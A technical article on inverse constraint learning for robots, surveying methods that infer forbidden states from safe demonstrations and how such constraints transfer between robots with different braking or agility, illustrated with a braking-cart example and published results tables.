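A margin audit and a targeted disturbance both require someone to specify what the robot must not hit. If nobody can, the builder has to infer the forbidden set from the demonstrations. Inverse constraint learning infers it from the rewards that the demonstrators passed up.

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with two bridges. The agent earns more reward the sooner it reaches its goal, and the lower bridge is quicker. In the real world a lion sits on the lower bridge, but the simulator contains no lion, so a policy trained in the simulator takes that bridge. The expert knows about the lion and takes the upper bridge. A learner that sees the expert choose the longer route can conclude that the lower bridge is off limits, without finding out why.

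Behavioural cloning would also pick the upper bridge. But imitation extends to a new task only if experts demonstrate that task too, as Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024) point out in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A robot that has learned which bridge to avoid could apply that knowledge to an errand nobody has demonstrated.

### What the learner has to know

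Most methods describe the task as a constrained decision problem. At each step t the robot is in a state s_t, takes an action a_t, earns a reward r(s_t, a_t) and incurs a cost c(s_t, a_t). The best policy solves

maximise E[Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t)] subject to E[Σ γ^t c(s_t, a_t)] ≤ α

Here E is the average over runs, γ is a discount factor that can give later steps less weight, and α is the budget for cost. A budget of zero forbids any action that has a cost, which suits a rule such as not hitting people, while a larger budget allows such actions occasionally. Ordinary constrained reinforcement learning uses r and c to find a policy, whereas inverse constraint learning uses r and the demonstrators' runs to find c.

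The learner therefore needs a task reward and demonstrators who earn close to the highest reward the constraint allows. *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* includes both in its problem definition. The learner also needs a dynamics model or a simulator to work out what else the robot could have done.

Suppose a planner that knows the reward but no constraints drives through cell X of a floor map in 60 per cent of its runs. If nothing forbids X and the demonstrators choose routes the way the planner does, 20 independent demonstrations all miss it with probability 0.4^20, or about 1 in 91 million, so chance is not a credible explanation. For a cell that the planner crosses in only 2 per cent of its runs, that probability is 0.98^20, or 67 per cent, so the absence of visits is almost no evidence of a constraint. Getting the probability below 5 per cent takes four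 demonstrations for cell X and 149 for the other cell.

The robot therefore learns a constraint only where violating it would increase the reward. It does not learn to avoid an open stairwell that lies on no useful route, however dangerous the stairwell is. If the stairwell is a shortcut in a later task, the robot will have no learned constraint against taking it.

### Maximum likelihood

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this reasoning into an algorithm. They assume that a demonstrator produces a feasible trajectory ξ with probability

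P(ξ) = exp(β R(ξ)) / Z

R(ξ) is the total reward of the trajectory ξ. The parameter β describes how closely the demonstrator follows the reward. At β = 0 the demonstrator acts randomly, and as β grows without limit its behaviour approaches perfect optimisation. Z is the sum of exp(β R) over all feasible trajectories, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Adding a constraint removes trajectories and so lowers Z. If the removed trajectories had a combined probability of p, Z falls to (1 − p) Z. Each remaining trajectory becomes 1/(1 − p) times as likely, so a set of N demonstrations that all remain becomes 1/(1 − p)^N times as likely. For cell X and 20 demonstrations, the factor is 2.5^20, or about 91 million again. The best constraint is the one that removes the most probability without removing any demonstration.

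The algorithm starts with no constraints and repeatedly adds the one that raises the likelihood most. It needs a stopping point because forbidding another unvisited cell never lowers the likelihood. Forbidding even the 2 per cent cell raises it by a factor of 1.5. Without a stopping point, the algorithm would eventually forbid everything the demonstrators didn't do, which is the same extreme answer that safe demonstrations alone allow.

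A candidate constraint can apply to a state, an action or a feature such as speed. Scobee and Sastry give the example of a generic car model that allows speeds of 500 km/h and accelerations of 12 m/s². If a particular car never exceeds 100 km/h or 4 m/s², a speed limit may explain the first and a weak engine the second. The demonstrations don't show which limit is legal and which is physical. A builder who transfers the learned constraints to a more powerful car would want to keep the speed limit but drop the acceleration limit.

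If one demonstrator cuts through region X once, the algorithm cannot forbid X, even if everyone else goes round it. Mixed data can therefore produce a constraint that is too weak.

Later work relaxes other restrictions. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, allow for random dynamics and estimate the demonstrator's tolerance for risk along with the constraint. Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference on Continuous State Spaces*, replace the grid of cells with continuous states. They use deep reinforcement learning to represent the likely trajectories, then sample trajectories to estimate how often they would break each candidate constraint.

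### Alternating between policy and constraint

Anwar and colleagues also wanted to avoid listing every state and action. They train a neural network ζ(s, a) that outputs a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means permitted, and alternate between two steps:

1. Train a policy to earn as much reward as possible while avoiding what ζ currently forbids.
2. Compare the policy's runs with the demonstrations. Raise ζ where the demonstrators went and lower it where the policy went.

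In the first round, the policy takes the lower bridge, so ζ falls there. In a later round, the policy switches to the upper bridge. Its runs then match the expert's, so the adjustments to ζ from the two sets of runs cancel. An extra term in the training objective rewards values of ζ near 1, which favours the fewest constraints that explain the data.

The learner can infer the constraint even if the simulator doesn't contain the lion, because it only has to detect that an unconstrained policy would choose the lower bridge and that the expert did not. This is an advantage over simulating failures, which requires a model of the harm itself.

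Kim and colleagues play the same game over several tasks at once, with one constraint shared between them. A cell that the robot has little reason to cross in one task may lie on the best route in another. If the planner crosses a cell in 2 per cent of runs on one task and 60 per cent on another, ten demonstrations of each would all miss it by chance about once in 12,000. Twenty demonstrations of the first task alone would all miss it by chance about two times in three, so they would not show whether the constraint forbids the cell.

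The procedure takes a lot of computation because every round involves more reinforcement learning. Anwar and colleagues reduce this by reusing runs from an older policy, with weights that correct for the change in ζ. They stop reusing the runs once the old and new policies differ too much.

### Reading a constraint off one path

In later work, Chou and colleagues examined the demonstrated path itself. If the path is locally optimal but the robot's dynamics allow a small change that would raise the reward, a constraint must rule that change out. Similarly, a string pulled tight around a post bends only where the post presses on it.

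The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions state this exactly. Zhang and colleagues write them for a constraint c(x_t, u_t) ≤ 0, where x_t is the state and u_t the control. Each step has a multiplier λ_t ≥ 0 that measures how hard the constraint presses on the path. The conditions require that

- the gradient of −Σ r(x_t, u_t) + Σ λ_t c(x_t, u_t), plus terms for the dynamics, is zero;
- λ_t c(x_t, u_t) = 0 at every step, so that the constraint presses only where the path touches its boundary.

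Suppose the cart's reward rises by one unit for each metre closer to the wall it stops, and an unknown rule requires a gap of at least θ. For a stopping gap g and multiplier λ, the KKT conditions give 1 − λ = 0 and λ(θ − g) = 0. Therefore λ = 1 and g = θ, so we can read θ from where the cart stops.

The drivers, however, stopped at gaps between 0.2 and 0.4 m, so no single θ can match them all. Practical versions of the method use the θ with the smallest total error. No demonstration may break the rule, so θ cannot exceed 0.2 m, and at that value it matches at least the closest stop exactly. The method therefore returns 0.2 m, although the cart could safely park 5 cm from the wall.

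If the builder knows the form of the constraint, such as a sphere of unknown radius, a standard solver can find the missing number. Zhang and colleagues did this with a learned dynamics model and one demonstration per task. They estimated an obstacle's radius as 0.22 instead of the true 0.20 for a simulated swimmer, and found the correct radius for a quadcopter. They estimated a position limit of −3.0 as −2.98 for one simulated runner but as −2.05 for a four-legged robot, whose demonstration was further from satisfying the optimality conditions.

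### Counterfactual KKT

Builders rarely know the form of the constraint. For that case Zhang and colleagues propose Counterfactual KKT, which represents the constraint as a neural network ĉ that should be positive in forbidden states. It combines the optimality conditions with synthetic examples of better-paid behaviour, and proceeds as follows:

1. Fit a neural network to predict the next state from the current state and action, using only the demonstrations.
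2. Take short windows from the demonstrations, 24 steps long in the main experiments, and add random changes to the actions.
3. Use the learned dynamics to predict where the original and changed actions would lead. Add up the reward in each case, plus an estimate of the reward still obtainable from the final state.
4. Keep the changed sequences that score higher than the original. Train ĉ to be positive on average along them, while applying the optimality conditions to the demonstrations.

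The estimate of future reward in step 3 matters because a sequence can collect more reward over 24 steps by ending in a state that leads to low reward later. Zhang and colleagues prove that every sequence that passes step 4 breaks the constraint at least once, provided that the expert is globally optimal and that the dynamics model and the estimate of future reward are exact. If a sequence didn't break the constraint, the expert could have followed it and continued from there, so the original run would not have been optimal.

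Real experts and learned models fall short of this, so Zhang and colleagues checked the sequences against the hidden constraints of five simulated walking and running tasks. Between 92 and 100 per cent of the sequences they kept contained a true violation. Long windows were important for some tasks. On the task with a position limit, no sequence was in violation after one step, but 83 per cent were after 24 steps.

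The loss on the demonstrations has four terms:

L = ‖∇L̂‖² + w_p max(ĉ, 0)² + w_c (λĉ)² + w_a |ĉ|

∇L̂ is the gradient from the first optimality condition, and the w's are fixed weights. The second term penalises ĉ for forbidding something the expert did. The third discourages pressure away from the boundary. The last pulls the boundary towards the demonstrated states by keeping ĉ from placing them all deep inside the permitted region. This is reasonable if the experts worked close to the limit, but not if they kept a wide margin.

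Zhang and colleagues also trained the two halves of the method separately. ĉ ranked states fairly well when trained with the synthetic sequences alone, but it rejected every transition in a test set of mixed quality. With the optimality conditions alone, on four of the five tasks it was too permissive and ranked states little better than chance. Training with both put the boundary much closer to the right place.

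The main comparison was with ICSDICE, an earlier method that learns a constraint from a fixed set of expert runs plus runs that may contain violations. Counterfactual KKT learned its constraint from 50,000 expert transitions, while ICSDICE had those and 200,000 others. The table shows how many steps of a 1,000-step episode violated the true constraint, averaged over ten repeats.

| Simulated robot and limit | ICSDICE | Counterfactual KKT |
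|---|---|---|
| Four-legged, forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| Four-legged, joint speeds | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| One-legged, foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 |
| Two-legged runner, position | 83.0 | 54.3 |
| Two-legged walker, forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 |

On the first task the total reward fell from 1,257 to 1,130. On the second and third it rose slightly, though by less than the variation between repeats. The walker still broke its speed limit on about one step in 13, so the learned constraint reduces violations but is far from guaranteeing that there are none.

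In four simulated mazes, the forbidden region that Counterfactual KKT recovered also matched the true one better than ICSDICE's did. Its overlap with the true region was 71 per cent of the area that either region covered, compared with 43 per cent for ICSDICE. This test measures the region's position more than its size, because Zhang and colleagues marked the 15 per cent of each map with the highest scores as forbidden. A planner using Counterfactual KKT's maps spent 4 to 9 per cent of its steps in the truly forbidden area, compared with 14 to 21 per cent with ICSDICE's. Some of these steps came from cutting corners, which the planner did on up to 6 per cent of steps even with the true map.

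The results are encouraging for a method that learns a constraint without examples of violations, but the test conditions suited it. In the mazes, a shortest-path planner generated the demonstrations, so they were nearly optimal. In two of the five robot tasks, the constraint limited forward speed, the same quantity that the reward encouraged. The method avoided unsafe data only when learning the constraint. To train the final robot policies, Zhang and colleagues used the same mixed data as ICSDICE, after removing the transitions that violated the learned constraint.

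### SafeQIL and the price of caution

In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) argue that judging whole trajectories makes a robot too cautious, because if one doubtful step marks a whole run as unsafe, the robot never learns how to get back to safety. Their algorithm, SafeQIL, changes the values that guide the policy instead of inferring an explicit constraint.

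SafeQIL trains a discriminator, a network that estimates how likely a state is to come from the demonstrations. The robot receives the task reward in familiar states and a penalty in unfamiliar ones. The penalty is the logarithm of the discriminator's estimate, and it grows as the state looks less familiar. SafeQIL also limits the Q-value, the total future reward expected from an action. For an unfamiliar state, training lowers this value if it exceeds the value at the most similar demonstrated state. A high task reward alone should then not lead the robot into unfamiliar states, but the robot still favours actions that lead back to familiar ones.

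Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded 40 human demonstrations by keyboard for each of four simulated tasks. The table gives the average reward, then the average safety cost, per episode. The unconstrained policy comes from the reinforcement-learning algorithm that SafeQIL is based on.

| Task | Unconstrained | SafeQIL | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation among obstacles | 27.5 / 49.2 | 5.3 / 34.2 | 11.4 / 0 |
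| Circling within boundaries | 58.8 / 392.2 | 27.1 / 29.3 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Pressing buttons | 19.5 / 299.3 | −3.8 / 70.1 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Pushing an object | 1.5 / 245.4 | −0.6 / 57.2 | 7.5 / 0 |

On the circling task, SafeQIL removed 93 per cent of the safety cost and kept nearly half of the reward. The trade-off was much worse on the other three tasks. On navigation, SafeQIL cut cost by 30 per cent but lost 81 per cent of the reward. On the last two tasks, cost fell by about 77 per cent but the reward became negative, so the robot was safer mainly because it no longer did the task. The human demonstrators incurred no safety cost on any task and earned more reward than SafeQIL on three of the four.

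The methods that infer an explicit constraint did not solve these tasks either. On navigation, Anwar and colleagues' method had a cost of 62.6, about the same as the 61.0 of the unconstrained algorithm it builds on. VICRL, which estimates a probability distribution over constraints, did better than SafeQIL on the circling task, with a cost of 5.5 and nearly the same reward, but its reward fell to −14.1 on the button task.

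### Habit, caution and wrong rewards

The figure of 1 in 91 million for cell X assumes 20 independent choices. If four operators instead recorded five runs each, and each kept to one route, they made only four independent choices. The probability that all four miss X by chance is 0.4^4, or about 1 in 39. With a single operator it is 40 per cent. A learner that counts 20 recordings as 20 choices will report a habit as a constraint with great confidence. Using more operators protects against this error better than asking the same one for more runs.

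Papadopoulos and Vouros found some evidence that the human demonstrator's habits affect the results. When they increased the number of demonstrations from 40 to up to 320, nearly all the methods they tested generally got worse. On the navigation task, SafeQIL's cost at 320 demonstrations varied so much that its mean plus one standard deviation slightly exceeded the unconstrained policy's. Papadopoulos and Vouros suspect that the demonstrator's strategy drifted between sessions, so that similar states came with conflicting actions, but they did not test this separately.

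Recording more demonstrators does not correct for caution they all share. The parameter β in the maximum-likelihood model accounts for only random mistakes, whereas cautious demonstrators all err in the same direction.

A wrong reward has similar effects. Suppose the reward counts only the length of the route, while the operators also avoid a rough patch of floor because it shakes the load. Only a constraint can then account for the detour, so the learner infers that the patch is forbidden. An error in the other direction hides constraints. If the reward undervalues a dangerous shortcut, the planner rarely takes it, so the demonstrators' avoidance of it provides little evidence of a constraint.

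Scobee and Sastry describe a partial remedy for cases where recordings exist from before the hazard appeared. They learn the reward from people walking through an empty space, then look for constraints in how people walk after an obstacle is added. Habits from the empty space become part of the reward, so the learner is less likely to mistake them for constraints.

Zhang and colleagues tested a learned reward in place of the exact one. With a network trained only to predict the reward's value, the four-legged robot with limited joint speeds violated its constraint on 89 steps per episode, compared with 15 with the exact reward. The optimality conditions use the reward's gradient, and a network can predict values accurately while getting gradients wrong. Training the network to also match the gradients reduced the violations to 67 steps, but this requires the true gradients, which are unavailable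 if the reward is unknown.

### Violations during training

The alternating methods learn by letting a policy try whatever the constraint inferred so far allows. In the early rounds that constraint rules out very little, so the policy heads for the most rewarding routes that the true constraint forbids. This is harmless in a simulator, but a real robot would cross the lower bridge in the first round. SafeQIL also practises in its environment during training, and even its finished policies broke the rules regularly.

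Offline methods avoid the practice but may only move the risk to an earlier stage. ICSDICE needs recordings from policies that may violate the constraint, and someone has to run those policies. Counterfactual KKT explores only in its learned dynamics model, but that model is trained only on safe demonstrations, so its predictions beyond them may be wrong, which would make the synthetic evidence wrong too.

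### Staying between the demonstrations

If the reward is unknown, a builder can use only the fact that the demonstrators were safe, without inferring what they avoided. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) do this in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*. They describe each policy by its feature expectations, the average totals of chosen quantities over a run, such as time spent near people or force on a shelf. The method requires each hidden cost to be a weighted sum of these features and to have a fixed limit.

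Suppose the hidden rule is 2f₁ + 3f₂ ≤ 12, and two demonstrators have feature expectations (3, 1) and (1, 3). Their costs are 9 and 11, so both obey the rule. A policy halfway between them has feature expectations (2, 2) and a cost of 10. The cost of any mixture lies between the costs of its parts. Therefore, every policy inside the convex hull of the demonstrations, the smallest convex region that contains them all, is safe. Lindner and colleagues show that this is the largest set with such a guarantee. The robot can then optimise a new reward within this set.

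The guarantee depends on choosing the right features. In the earlier example, the demonstrators pass a post on the left half the time and on the right the other half. If the only feature is average sideways position, a policy that drives straight into the post falls midway between the left and right passes, inside the hull. The theorem doesn't apply here because hitting the post can't be expressed as a weighted sum of sideways positions. If the feature is instead time in contact with the post, every demonstration scores zero, so the hull excludes the policy that collides.

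The rule also limits an average across runs, so a policy can satisfy it even if an individual run exceeds the limit. If the demonstrators were cautious, the robot stays within their range of behaviour until someone demonstrates a wider one.

### Asking for informative demonstrations

A builder who can still record demonstrations can choose tasks that give the demonstrator a reason to cross the uncertain places. This could raise the share of runs in which the planner crosses a given cell from 2 to 60 per cent, and cut the number of demonstrations needed from 149 to four.

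Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, automate the choice of which demonstration to request. They use the optimality conditions to find the states where each demonstrated path touches the constraint boundary, and fit a Gaussian process to them, a statistical model that estimates the constraint at every point and the uncertainty of that estimate. They draw several plausible boundaries from the model and find the most uncertain point on each. They then choose a start and a goal so that the shortest safe path between them should touch the boundary near that point, request the demonstration and update the model.

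In simulations of a wheeled robot with three differently shaped forbidden regions, the method classified 99.6 to 100 per cent of test points correctly, compared with 94.9 to 99.1 per cent when starts and goals were chosen at random. For a quadcopter, active selection reduced the error from 5.8 to 0.8 per cent. Most of the improvement came near the edges of the forbidden regions, where accuracy matters most. Qiu and colleagues also report better results on a real seven-joint arm, but give no accuracy figure because sampling a seven-dimensional space evenly is difficult.

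In the simulations, an optimiser produced the requested demonstrations and followed the boundary exactly. A person asked to drive close to a hazard will probably keep a margin, and the model will place the boundary at the edge of that margin. The requests also need checking, because Qiu and colleagues' settings accept most start and goal points if the model gives them a 55 per cent chance of being safe, and some at 30 per cent. An optimiser can fail on an impossible request without harm, but before moving a real robot to a starting position, somebody has to confirm that the position is safe.

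## What an inferred constraint describes, and when it carries over to another robot

A builder who has inferred a constraint from one robot's demonstrations will often want to use it on another. The new robot may have weaker brakes, or it may be the old robot carrying a heavy load. Changing the robot changes the inevitable-failure set but not the failure set, so it matters which one the learner recovered. Qadri and colleagues prove that an ideal learner recovers the inevitable-failure set.

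### Why demonstrations cannot tell the two sets apart

The proof starts by comparing two experts with the same reward. One tries to stay out of the failure set, while the other tries to stay out of the larger inevitable-failure set. Entering the larger set leads to failure, so an expert who wants to avoid failure must avoid that whole set. An expert who avoids the larger set also avoids the failure set inside it. Both experts can therefore choose from the same policies, and because they share a reward, the same policies are best for both. On the cart, a driver who only wants to avoid touching the wall behaves just like a driver who never lets the gap fall below v²/2, so their recordings don't show which rule they had in mind.

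The proof then works out which set the learner returns. The learner starts with no constraint and trains a policy on the task reward plus a bonus for randomness, so this policy reaches every state with some probability. A classifier then compares the states that the learner and the expert visit. If ρ_L(s) and ρ_E(s) are how often they visit state s, the best classifier gives the score

ĉ(s) = log(ρ_L(s) / ρ_E(s))

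The score is infinite in every state that the learner visits and the expert never does. The expert never enters the inevitable-failure set and, by assumption, visits every state outside it. After a single round of comparison, the score is therefore infinite on exactly the inevitable-failure set.

The assumption that experts cover the whole safe region is the hardest to meet. In the proof, it holds because the expert's objective includes a bonus for randomness, which few human drivers have. Pooling tasks weakens the assumption, because the demonstrations from all the tasks only have to cover the region together. The proof also requires an exact solution to each training problem and a classifier that can represent any function of the state.

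The inevitable-failure set is formally defined for the worst disturbance, so an expert who meets a milder one may pass through the set unharmed. Suppose the cart's brakes vary between 0.8 and 1 m/s² from day to day. The worst-case set then extends to 0.625 m at full speed, but on a day when the brakes reach 1 m/s², a driver can start braking at 0.55 m and still stop. A learner that uses this run will infer a set that is too small for days when the brakes are weaker.

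In theory, Zhang and colleagues' lemma about higher-reward behaviour seems to avoid the result, because it guarantees a violation of the constraint itself and not just a state from which violation is inevitable. The lemma assigns a value of minus infinity to any state with no safe continuation, so a sequence that leaves the cart at full speed 0.4 m from the wall never counts as higher-reward. In practice, the method estimates these values from the experts' returns, and no expert was ever at full speed at 0.4 m. If the estimate there is too high, the method treats the sequence as evidence of a violation, and the learned constraint includes states that belong only to the inevitable-failure set.

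### The test on a simulated car

Qadri and colleagues tested their result on a simulated car that has to reach a goal without entering a circle of radius 1. The car's state is its position and heading. It moves forwards at a speed of 0.6 unless the controller intervenes, and a disturbance can push it at up to 0.6 along each axis. In the agile version, the controller can change the speed by up to 1.5 and turn the car at a rate of up to 1.5. In the sluggish version, both limits are 0.7.

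When the car faces the circle and the disturbance pushes it straight ahead, the agile car can reverse at 0.9, so it still backs away at 0.3. The sluggish car can reverse at only 0.1, so the disturbance carries it forwards at 0.5 and it has to turn in time to miss the circle. The sluggish car's inevitable-failure set is therefore clearly larger than the circle, while the agile car's is close to the circle.

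Qadri and colleagues trained the expert policies with full knowledge of the obstacle. They inferred a constraint for each version from about 200 demonstrations with varied starts and goals, using the multi-task method of Kim and colleagues. They also computed the true inevitable-failure sets with a standard solver on a grid of 200 × 200 × 200 states. Both learned sets resembled the computed ones, with some classification errors.

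Qadri and colleagues attribute these errors to thin coverage. They limited the experiment to about 200 tasks because the method trains a full policy for each one. Repeating the experiment with more tasks would test this explanation. The results support the theorem, but they come from one system with three state variables and no human demonstrators.

Qadri and colleagues note that research on constraint inference commonly uses agile simulated robots, for which the two sets are nearly the same. This may be why the distinction is easy to miss.

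### Habits in the learned set

Real demonstrators leave parts of the safe region unvisited, and the classifier marks those parts as unsafe too. At full speed the cart needs 0.5 m to stop, but its learned boundary is 0.7 m because the demonstrators habitually kept an extra 0.2 m of distance.

The inferred 0.7 m boundary combines a 0.5 m stopping distance with a 0.2 m margin kept out of habit, so it does not scale in proportion to stopping distance when the brakes change. If the braking deceleration halves, the stopping distance doubles to 1.0 m, and the same habit would put the boundary at 1.2 m. A builder who mistakes the whole 0.7 m for stopping distance would double it to 1.4 m.

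Recordings at several speeds can separate the two parts if the builder knows the braking formula. The closest recorded gap is 0.7 m at 1 m/s and 0.325 m at 0.5 m/s. The formula m + v²/(2a) matches both gaps only if the margin m is 0.2 m and the deceleration a is 1 m/s². This works because the drivers braked fully. A driver who always brakes gently, at 0.5 m/s², produces the same curve of gap against speed as a cart with weak brakes.

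Chou and colleagues tried to allow for imperfect human driving in a simulator. They treated any path whose cost was below 90 per cent of the human path's cost as certainly unsafe. Between 90 and 100 per cent, the assumed probability that a path was unsafe fell steadily from 1 to 0. The recovered set had a larger error than in any of their other experiments. They expected this because some paths would be labelled wrongly.

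The inference method also adds errors. When Zhang and colleagues gave ICSDICE the correct form of a position limit whose true value was −3.0, it estimated −1.23 for the two-legged runner and −3.99 for the four-legged robot. The first estimate excludes a large safe area, while the second allows the robot to go almost one unit past the true limit. A builder who reuses such an estimate on another robot also transfers the error.

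### From a sluggish robot to an agile one, and back

A constraint inferred from a sluggish robot makes an agile robot too cautious. Suppose the demonstrations came from a cart that brakes at 0.5 m/s², and the drivers used its full braking ability. The learned rule then requires a gap of at least v². A cart that brakes at 1 m/s² could safely pass the 0.5 m mark at 1 m/s, but the rule limits it to 0.71 m/s there, so it takes 2.0 s to cover the last metre instead of 1.5 s. The effect can be much worse in a narrow passage, where the states forbidden for the sluggish robot may fill the whole passage and leave the agile robot no permitted route.

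In the other direction, a constraint learned from a very agile robot is close to the failure set itself. Qadri and colleagues conclude that a sluggish robot trained to respect it will behave correctly, because avoiding the failure set and avoiding the robot's own inevitable-failure set lead to the same policy. If the constraint comes from a moderately agile robot, they expect the sluggish robot to be somewhat too cautious, because it must avoid states that are not failures in themselves. These conclusions follow from the definitions, and Qadri and colleagues did not train policies to test them.

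On the cart, even a constraint from a moderately agile robot costs nothing. Suppose a load doubles the cart's mass while the braking force stays the same. The deceleration halves to 0.5 m/s², and the cart needs 1.0 m to stop from full speed. The outcome depends on how the builder uses what the old cart taught:

| Use on the loaded cart | Starts braking at | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the average demonstrator | 0.8 m | Hits the wall at 0.45 m/s |
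| Filter at the learned boundary, habit included | 0.7 m | Hits the wall at 0.55 m/s |
| Filter at the old cart's true boundary | 0.5 m | Hits the wall at 0.71 m/s |
| Train a policy to stay out of the old cart's true set | 1.0 m | Stops just short of the wall |

A filter that intervenes only when the robot reaches the boundary relies on the robot being able to escape from there, which it could do only with the old brakes. Removing the drivers' habits from the learned set makes this filter less safe, because those habits provided its only margin for error.

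Training works because a cart that starts braking less than 1.0 m from the wall ends up in forbidden states, so the policy learns to brake earlier. But the training has to use the new brakes. In a simulator with the old brakes, the policy would learn to brake at 0.5 m, and the loaded cart would again hit the wall at 0.71 m/s.

### Limits on what a learner can identify

Some methods express a constraint as a penalty subtracted from the robot's reward. Lindner and colleagues prove in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* that a single penalty may fail to explain two tasks that share a constraint, even if the learner is given both rewards.

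For example, suppose a rule lets delivery robots use a busy corridor in at most one run in five. The corridor saves 10 s on one task and 30 s on another, and the experts use it exactly as often as the rule allows. If the penalty for using the corridor is smaller than the saving, it is best to use it every time, and if the penalty is larger, it is best never to use it. To explain the experts' behaviour, the penalty must therefore equal the saving, which is 10 s on one task and 30 s on the other. Even that penalty doesn't enforce the rule, because it makes every frequency equally good, including using the corridor in every run.

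Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the reverse of constraint inference, where the learner knows the constraints and infers the reward. They show that when the objective includes a strictly convex term, such as a bonus for randomness, adding the right penalties to the reward turns a constrained problem into an equivalent unconstrained one. However, a reward that includes these penalties may not work under other dynamics or constraints. They prove that a learned reward is guaranteed to carry over to new dynamics and constraints only if it equals the true reward up to a constant.

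Other results on inferring rewards also show the risk of getting the dynamics wrong. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that none of the standard models of demonstrator behaviour is robust to a wrong model of how actions change the state. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) bounds the learner's loss of performance using the distance between its dynamics and the expert's, and proposes a more robust algorithm. A bound on average performance doesn't guarantee safety near a wall, where a small change in braking can decide whether the robot crashes.

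Kim and colleagues give conditions under which a learned constraint keeps a robot safe on tasks nobody demonstrated, but they do not account for errors caused by having a finite number of demonstrations.

Chou and colleagues prove a limit on how much of an unsafe set a learner can identify from safe demonstrations. If a robot moves at most 0.1 m per step, the learner can be certain only about unsafe states within 0.1 m of the set's edge. Any path to a deeper state first crosses this outer strip, and that crossing alone could explain why the demonstrator avoided the path. The learner may not be able to identify the whole strip either. For instance, if demonstrators minimise path length, it can't identify the cells along a long straight edge, because no shorter path crosses only one of them.

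A ground robot that can't cross the strip will never reach the interior, so it does no harm that the inferred constraint doesn't cover the interior. A drone given the same constraint could fly over the strip and land there.

### Features that do not depend on the robot

Qadri and colleagues suggest learning the constraint from features that don't depend on the robot's dynamics. For the cart, this means leaving out speed, so the learner can only express a minimum distance from the wall. No driver came closer than 0.2 m, so the learned constraint rules out every position closer than that. A planner with a model of the loaded cart's braking can then calculate that the cart must start braking 1.2 m from the wall.

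The position rule is unsuitable for triggering a filter, because even the original cart would hit the wall at 0.77 m/s if it started braking at 0.2 m. The builder first has to use the rule to compute the new robot's inevitable-failure set, which is practical only for simple systems. The grid in the car experiment had 8 million cells, and a grid over six state variables at the same resolution would have 64 trillion.

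Anwar and colleagues had already tested something close to this. They learned a constraint from a simulated four-legged robot that had to stay on one side of a boundary, then trained two other robots to respect it. One was the same robot with two legs disabled, and the other was a simple point robot with a different reward. For the point robot, they relearned the constraint from position alone. Both robots reached expert-level performance. Two simpler ways of learning the constraint also prevented violations, but they forbade so much that the robots earned less reward than policies that ignored the constraint. The result is encouraging, although a fixed boundary is an easy case because the constraint depends only on position.

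Lindner and colleagues tested their convex-hull method at a simulated road intersection. The features included speed, position, and indicators for crashing or leaving the road. They inferred the constraints in traffic with very defensive drivers, then trained new policies for traffic with very aggressive ones. These policies stayed safe, whereas an idealised copy of the original demonstrators did not. When the optimiser found no policy within the safe set, a default controller made the car wait in front of the intersection. The experiment changed the other drivers' behaviour, so it doesn't show what happens when the car's brakes get weaker.

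*Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) separates the reward for the robot's task from a residual reward that penalises constraint violations on any task. It learns the residual with one object and reuses it with new objects with different dynamic properties.

Features that leave out speed also have a drawback, because they cannot express a rule such as a speed limit near people.

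### Intersecting sets from several robots

For future work, Qadri and colleagues also suggest collecting demonstrations on robots with different dynamics, inferring a set of forbidden states from each robot's demonstrations, and keeping only the states common to every set. This intersection should approximate the failure set, since a state from which one robot cannot avoid failure may be safe for another.

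Intersecting the sets would add little for the cart. Carts that decelerate at 0.5, 1 and 2 m/s² have full-speed boundaries at 1.0, 0.5 and 0.25 m. Each set lies inside the next larger one, so the intersection is the set of the cart with the best brakes. Intersecting helps more when the robots have different strengths, for example when one brakes well and another turns well.

The intersection is also vulnerable to errors, because a dangerous state left out of any one learned set is left out of the intersection too. If each of five sets independently has a 5 per cent chance of leaving out a given dangerous state, the intersection has a 23 per cent chance of leaving it out.

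## Treating the region near the demonstrations as the safe region

Constraint inference needs a task reward to identify higher-reward behaviour that the demonstrators did not choose. Without a trustworthy reward, a builder can instead treat the region around the recorded states as safe and everything beyond it as unsafe.

Many methods of this kind learn a barrier function, which turns the region into a limit on the robot's actions, because the region alone doesn't determine when the robot should brake.

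### What a barrier function permits

A barrier function h gives every state x a number that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. It also has to satisfy a condition on its rate of change, ḣ. At every state in the region, the robot must have at least one action u for which

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α h(x)

Here α is a positive constant, though the general definition allows other increasing functions of h in place of αh. The condition allows h to fall quickly far from the edge, only slowly close to the edge, and not at all on the edge. A robot that starts inside the set and always picks an action that meets the condition therefore stays inside.

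For the cart, a natural choice for h is the gap minus the stopping distance. Full braking is 1 m/s², so h = g − v²/2, where g is the gap in metres and v is the speed in m/s. If the cart brakes at b m/s², then ḣ = −v(1 − b), and the condition becomes v(1 − b) ≤ αh. The table shows the gentlest braking that satisfies this condition at full speed when α is 2 per second.

| Gap | h | Gentlest braking permitted |
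|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 0.5 | None |
| 0.8 m | 0.3 | 0.4 m/s² |
| 0.6 m | 0.1 | 0.8 m/s² |
| 0.5 m | 0 | 1.0 m/s² (full braking) |

With α = 10, the cart could cruise until 0.6 m and would then have to brake much more abruptly. The edge of the safe set stays at 0.5 m in both cases.

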